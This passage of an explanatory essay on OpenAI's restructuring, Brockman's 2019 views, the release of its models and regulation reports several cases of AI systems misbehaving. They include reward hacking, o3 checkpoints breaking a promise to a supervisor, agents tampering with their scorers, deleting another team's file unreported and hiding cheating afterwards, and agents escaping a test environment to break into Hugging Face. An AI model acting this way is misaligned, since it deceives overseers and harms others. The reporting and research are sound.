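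The nonprofit's control over the company's directors may also be weaker than it seems. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards at the time of the conversion, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove company directors too, though no more than a third of them in any 12 months. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is arguably a counterexample, but he was reinstated within days.

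On the other hand, two public officials can now go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises, which puts part of the safeguard outside the company. Delaware's attorney general already represented the nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law. That arrangement is odd, because the beneficiaries are "all of humanity" and only Delaware's voters elect the attorney general.

### The Foundation's money

The conversion made the nonprofit extremely rich on paper. It entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $167 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of that was equity in the company, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The total has probably risen since, because investors valued OpenAI more highly in 2026.

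The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many shares this could be.

The Foundation has spent much less. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board had urged OpenAI to put significantly more into the nonprofit. Inside Philanthropy (2026) described plans to spend $1 billion in 2026 on disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

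A billion dollars is about 0.6% of $167 billion. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which would be over $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. It is also new, and nearly all its wealth is in a company that was still private at the end of 2025, so it can't sell shares on an exchange. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), but gave no date for spending it.

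A stock-market listing would make the shares easier to sell. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company had not decided when to go ahead. A listing would also bring in many new shareholders who had not signed an agreement with the purple-box notice that OpenAI's mission comes before profit.

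### Caps and shares compared

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost from the conversion depends mostly on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Let V be all the value OpenAI ever pays to its owners, and let C be the sum of everyone's caps. In a simplified version of the 2019 design, the nonprofit gets V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. With a fixed share s, it gets sV. The two are equal when

V − C = sV, so V = C/(1 − s).

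The fixed share is worth more below the break-even point, and the caps are worth more above it. If C is $500 billion, an invented figure, and s is 26%, the break-even point is 500/0.74, or about $676 billion.

| Value paid to owners (V) | Nonprofit's part under caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
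| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The real value of C is uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion. That would put the break-even point at $368 billion, well below OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low even at the time, and OpenAI has raised more money since.

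A valuation, however, is closer to an average over many possible futures than to V itself, and averages favour the caps. If C stays at $500 billion, and V has a 90% chance of being $300 billion and a 10% chance of being $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get an average of $950 billion under the caps and about $330 billion with its 26%. But in nine cases out of ten, the caps would leave it with nothing. A charity that wants to fund medical research this decade could reasonably prefer the shares, while someone who expects AGI to transform the economy will think the exchange is terrible. Mowshowitz puts the loss at more than $250 billion, though he is reasonably happy with the new rules on control.

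The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- The warrant would raise the nonprofit's share in the best cases. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that it could bring in "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion. With the invented C, the caps would have given the nonprofit $4.5 trillion at that level, against $1.3 trillion plus the warrant.
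- New shares can dilute the 26%. Under the old design, new investment and the annual increases would have raised C.
- V itself may depend on the structure. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many investors had refused to put money in because of the nonprofit's control. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising.
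- Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant's 15-year deadline rewards the Foundation for speed when the public might be better off with caution.

None of these seems likely to close the gap at $10 trillion. Brockman told Fridman in 2019 that a very large outcome was "the case that we're optimizing for", in which an AGI would create astronomical value and the caps would be a small fraction of it. The new design does better if OpenAI becomes a fairly ordinary technology giant, but much worse if it builds AGI, as it was founded to do.

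Even the caps wouldn't have determined who benefits. Brockman said the value would be "owned by the world", but the legal owner would have been a nonprofit whose board could decide how to spend it. OpenAI never explained how eight board members would distribute trillions of dollars among the world's eight billion people. People can also benefit without owning anything, through cheaper medicine or free software, and neither design covers this in much detail.

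### Musk's lawsuit and Brockman's stake

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in February 2018, sued over its move away from nonprofit status, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund. Evidence at the 2026 trial showed that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, and that in a 2017 journal entry he had asked himself what would get him to $1 billion.

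The entry shows that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while the founders were discussing a for-profit company. It doesn't show that this was why he wanted one, since OpenAI did need money.

OpenAI produced evidence that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. The founders' published emails include a 2017 message in which Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The evidence undermines the idea that Musk objected to profit on principle, but it is less relevant to whether OpenAI kept its promises to the public.

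The trial didn't answer that question. Musk lost because he had brought his claims too late, which left the merits undecided.

In 2019 Brockman told Fridman that, if OpenAI succeeded, the amount going to investors and employees would look similar to the returns from "a pretty successful startup". He said this to show how little insiders would take compared with everyone else, but there is now no limit on what they can take. Brockman's own holding is worth $30 billion, more than the total value that all but a few startups ever reach. It would have been an unremarkable 6% of OpenAI at the October 2025 valuation, and less at any higher one, but his remark was about amounts rather than percentages.

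Brockman's defence in 2026 was that OpenAI had changed its structure but not its mission. The wording of the mission has survived, and the attorneys general made OpenAI keep it. OpenAI had also warned in 2019 that the structure might change. But when Fridman asked Brockman that year how OpenAI would stop profit from pulling it away from its mission, he largely answered by describing the structure.

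## Safety, the release of models, competition and regulation

A company's structure can determine who controls an AGI, but the AGI also has to do what those people want. Brockman expected it to learn to do this from people.

### Learning values from data

Brockman compared teaching AI systems human preferences to teaching them to tell cats from dogs. Nobody can write out rules for telling pictures of the two apart, but neural networks learn to do it from examples. He said OpenAI's systems were starting to learn human preferences in the same way, though the work was still at the "proof of concept" stage. He also gave the example of children, who can grow up to be good or evil and learn many of their values from feedback.

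Both comparisons have weaknesses. People nearly always agree on which picture shows a cat but often disagree about what is good. Children are born with a good deal of human nature, and even well-raised ones learn to hide things from their parents.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic method in 2017:

1. The system produces two outputs, A and B, and a person picks the better one.
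2. Researchers fit a second network, the reward model, to many such choices. It gives each output a score r, and they assume that a person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores two points more than B, that is about 88%.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the system to produce outputs with high scores. People then compare some of the new outputs, and the cycle repeats.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, without anyone defining one for it, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 later in 2019 and to GPT-3 by early 2022. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT came out of the same work, so Brockman was right that the method could be made practical.

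The main objection is that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what they want. In another of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A more capable system could learn more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the right things, this system behaves exactly like one with good values.

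Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then got a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

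Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that left out safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn a reward.

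A similar test on coding style makes it less likely that the model was just becoming more obedient in general. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less. The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) also describes a check of the method on models deliberately trained to flatter either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each time which of the three the model had been trained to flatter.

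These versions of o3 were never released to the public, and automatic graders scored them, whereas Brockman was talking about human preferences. But a reward model trained on such preferences is also a grader. Safety training may not solve the problem, because a model that follows its grader can learn that the grader now rewards honesty.

Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that Astra was OpenAI's "most aligned model yet", and this claim has some independent support. The security startup Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

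Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages models' cheating rates over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a November update, had the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of any model.

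A few months earlier, OpenAI's models had looked much less impressive. In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, three of them cheated in between 11.4% and 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that most models would not admit it afterwards. OpenAI may have improved a lot since then, but the two sets of figures come from different tests, so they can't show by how much.

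A model that aims to please graders would also have a low cheating rate if it recognised a safety test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model could still guess that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 treat a conflict between grader and user as a test and side with the user. Still, 0.8% is much better than 62.8%, and it is good evidence that Astra rarely cheats under conditions like these, though it is weaker evidence about why.

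Even if an AI system were perfectly obedient, Brockman thought the most important question would still be "who's the operator", along with what the operator wants and how that affects everyone else. He said people discussed this far less than they should. He wanted the United States, China, Russia and every other country to be able to keep living as they saw fit alongside very powerful AI, but admitted that nobody had a ready answer.

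OpenAI has had to decide in practice whose values its models should follow. To tune GPT-3, it hired about 40 contractors to compare the model's answers. They agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons, so even a small group didn't share a single set of preferences. Since 2024, OpenAI has also published a ranking of whose instructions its models should follow, with its own rules first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. The ranking makes sense as a protection against misuse, but it lets one company largely decide a question about the whole world's values.

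### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full one. Brockman told Fridman that the model had learned from the internet, including its biased and offensive parts, and would write on almost any topic. He worried about fake news and abusive content. People had already used the small version to imitate politicians and their own Facebook messages. But he liked the thought of science-fiction authors using it to find ideas.

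Brockman said the decision about releasing GPT-2 could have gone either way, and that OpenAI was partly practising for stronger models. He compared it with responsible disclosure in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and goes public if it doesn't act. The security community took years to agree on this, and Brockman thought the reaction to GPT-2 showed that AI had no equivalent.

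The comparison doesn't fit GPT-2 very well, because no software patch could make people less ready to believe fake news. It fits the AI of 2026 better, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people fix them before attackers get a similar model.

Critics disagreed about whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2, and each side said the answer was obvious. Brockman thought this disagreement "almost definitionally" meant that holding it back was correct, because people should default to caution when the answer isn't obvious. But disagreement only shows that the answer is uncertain. Whether to wait also depends on how much harm would result from wrongly releasing the model or wrongly withholding it.

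Suppose there is a probability p that release would do harm H. Suppose also that waiting reveals whether the model is harmful, and that if it turns out to be safe, the delay has cost D. Waiting is then better than releasing at once by

pH − (1 − p)D.

If p is one half, waiting is better whenever the harm is greater than the loss from delay. If p is 5%, the harm has to be more than 19 times as great. The loss from delaying GPT-2 was small because hardly anyone needed it urgently. OpenAI could also release it later, but couldn't take it back once it was out. Those are good reasons for the decision, and the disagreement over it doesn't make them any stronger.

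OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model that November. It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That was mildly reassuring, though nobody could have misused OpenAI's full model before its release. A delay protects people only while nobody else can build the same model, and by November two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing.

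Brockman predicted in 2019 that OpenAI would definitely not want to release some future models "into the wild". OpenAI later began keeping its main models on its own computers and selling access, which it can withdraw. It did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. One of the models it released then, gpt-oss-120b, has since been useful for safety research, including work by Højmark and colleagues.

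Constantin reported that OpenAI released Astra first to business users in a programme called Daybreak, on 3 September 2026, and that it planned a version with extra cybersecurity guardrails for paying ChatGPT users. Both versions block the most advanced cyber capabilities. Altman said the release had taken longer than he had hoped.

But Brockman had also become more worried about the harm that waiting could do. He told Stratechery that when models with strong cyber skills appeared, there was an instinct to "restrict access massively", and that this meant "there's time that defenders lost". He added that starting a couple of months earlier would have meant working with much weaker models. In the formula, D had become large because defenders needed the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

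This makes his 2019 rule hard to apply. Caution had meant holding a model back, but that is also risky if attackers will soon have a similar one. Keeping a model inside the company isn't completely safe either. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

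### Telling people from machines

Fridman wondered how people would cope with an internet full of clever bots. Brockman thought that telling humans from machines by what they write or do was ultimately "a losing battle". Captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, had worked only for a while, and he could barely solve them himself. He suggested checking where content comes from instead, through verified identities or networks of people with good reputations. He saw that this could threaten privacy and anonymity.

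Brockman seems to have been right that telling AI from humans is a losing battle. In 2019 OpenAI could detect text by the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. The detector it released in January 2023 caught only 26% of AI-written text, and OpenAI withdrew it six months later. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time.

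Verifying identity is difficult. Brockman illustrated the problem with a 2017 US government consultation on internet rules, which received millions of automatically generated comments. New York's attorney general later found that a campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions of them under real people's names without their consent. A name is therefore not enough to verify someone's identity, and stronger checks are more intrusive. World, for example, which Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to confirm that they are human.

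Brockman didn't think it mattered much whether a person or an AI wrote a good joke, but he wanted "hard lines" against AI that deceives people by pretending to be human. The European Union's AI Act now contains such a rule, requiring developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious. His two views are in tension. If nobody can tell machines from people, such a rule will mostly bind companies that were already willing to obey it, and fraudsters can ignore it with little risk.

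### Helping a rival that is ahead

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would vary, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Brockman feared a race to build AGI. As a remedy, he told Fridman that OpenAI would not try to overtake a leader that shared its mission, because it shouldn't matter which company builds AGI if everyone benefits. In March 2019 OpenAI had gone further, saying it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing.

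The promise to stand aside for a rival was still in the Charter when OpenAI converted its business in October 2025, and OpenAI is still required to publish the Charter. It is less clear how binding the promise is, because the mission now overrides profit only on safety and security. Standing aside probably counts as a safety decision, since OpenAI justified the promise on safety grounds in 2019, but shareholders who stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars might well dispute that.

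OpenAI has never announced that it was using the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. Reports at the time described the approach as part of the search for a new leader, and there is no sign that the board thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

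One reason for not using the promise is that OpenAI regards itself as the leader. Another is that its trigger is almost impossible to test from outside:

- OpenAI decides which rivals share its values, and it has published no criteria for this.
- The odds of success depend on what counts as AGI, which is still in dispute.
- A good forecast would need information about a rival's unreleased models, which rivals keep secret.
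- The clause assumes that one project is clearly ahead. If three companies each have a better-than-even chance within two years, it doesn't settle which of them the others should help.

OpenAI could fix some of this by stating a definition and asking outside forecasters for the odds. It would still need a rival that wanted its help, and competition authorities might object if two of the largest AI companies agreed to stop competing. None of OpenAI's main competitors seems to have made as explicit a promise, so OpenAI's is still unilateral, and Brockman had said a unilateral promise would not be enough.

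### Measurement before regulation

In April 2019 Brockman said OpenAI's message to lawmakers was that "it's not the time for regulation, it is the time for measurement". He wanted bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to track what AI could do and how fast it was improving, with rules for AGI to come later. He warned that it was easy to smother a young field, but he also rejected pushing ahead without involving anyone else. He thought existing regulators should already be overseeing narrower uses of AI.

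The United States later built much of what Brockman asked for. It set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

Brockman had not said how to tell when it was time for rules. In May 2023 he seemed to think that time was close, at least for the most powerful systems. He, Altman and Sutskever wrote in an OpenAI blog post that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The agency would inspect the largest projects, require audits and be able to restrict how companies used their systems. They wanted it to leave alone any models below a high threshold.

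OpenAI was less supportive of actual bills. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It argued that the federal government should set such rules. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", although in 2023 he had proposed licences for the most capable models.

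Brockman has also spent his own money on politics. In August 2025 he was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). The group started with more than $100 million in commitments, and it campaigns for a single national AI policy instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Brockman and his wife Anna also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. He has said their donations support policies that advance American innovation.

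Wanting strong federal rules is consistent with opposing 50 different sets of state rules. But Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier AI models by early December 2026, so blocking state laws would in practice have left very few rules. That position is hard to reconcile with the 2023 blog post, unless Brockman changed his mind about how urgent the rules were. California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

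Federal testing is still voluntary. Brockman told reporters at Astra's launch that the US government had reviewed the model and requested no changes. Constantin points out that the review framework is expressly not a system of advance approval, and that the European Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

The White House also decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI, according to Hiscott and colleagues. That undermines one of Brockman's main reasons for starting with measurement, which was to help people outside the laboratories understand how advanced the technology was and how fast it was moving. Government testers may now know a lot about Astra, but the public can't see what standard they used, and OpenAI could legally have released the model even if the testers had asked for changes.
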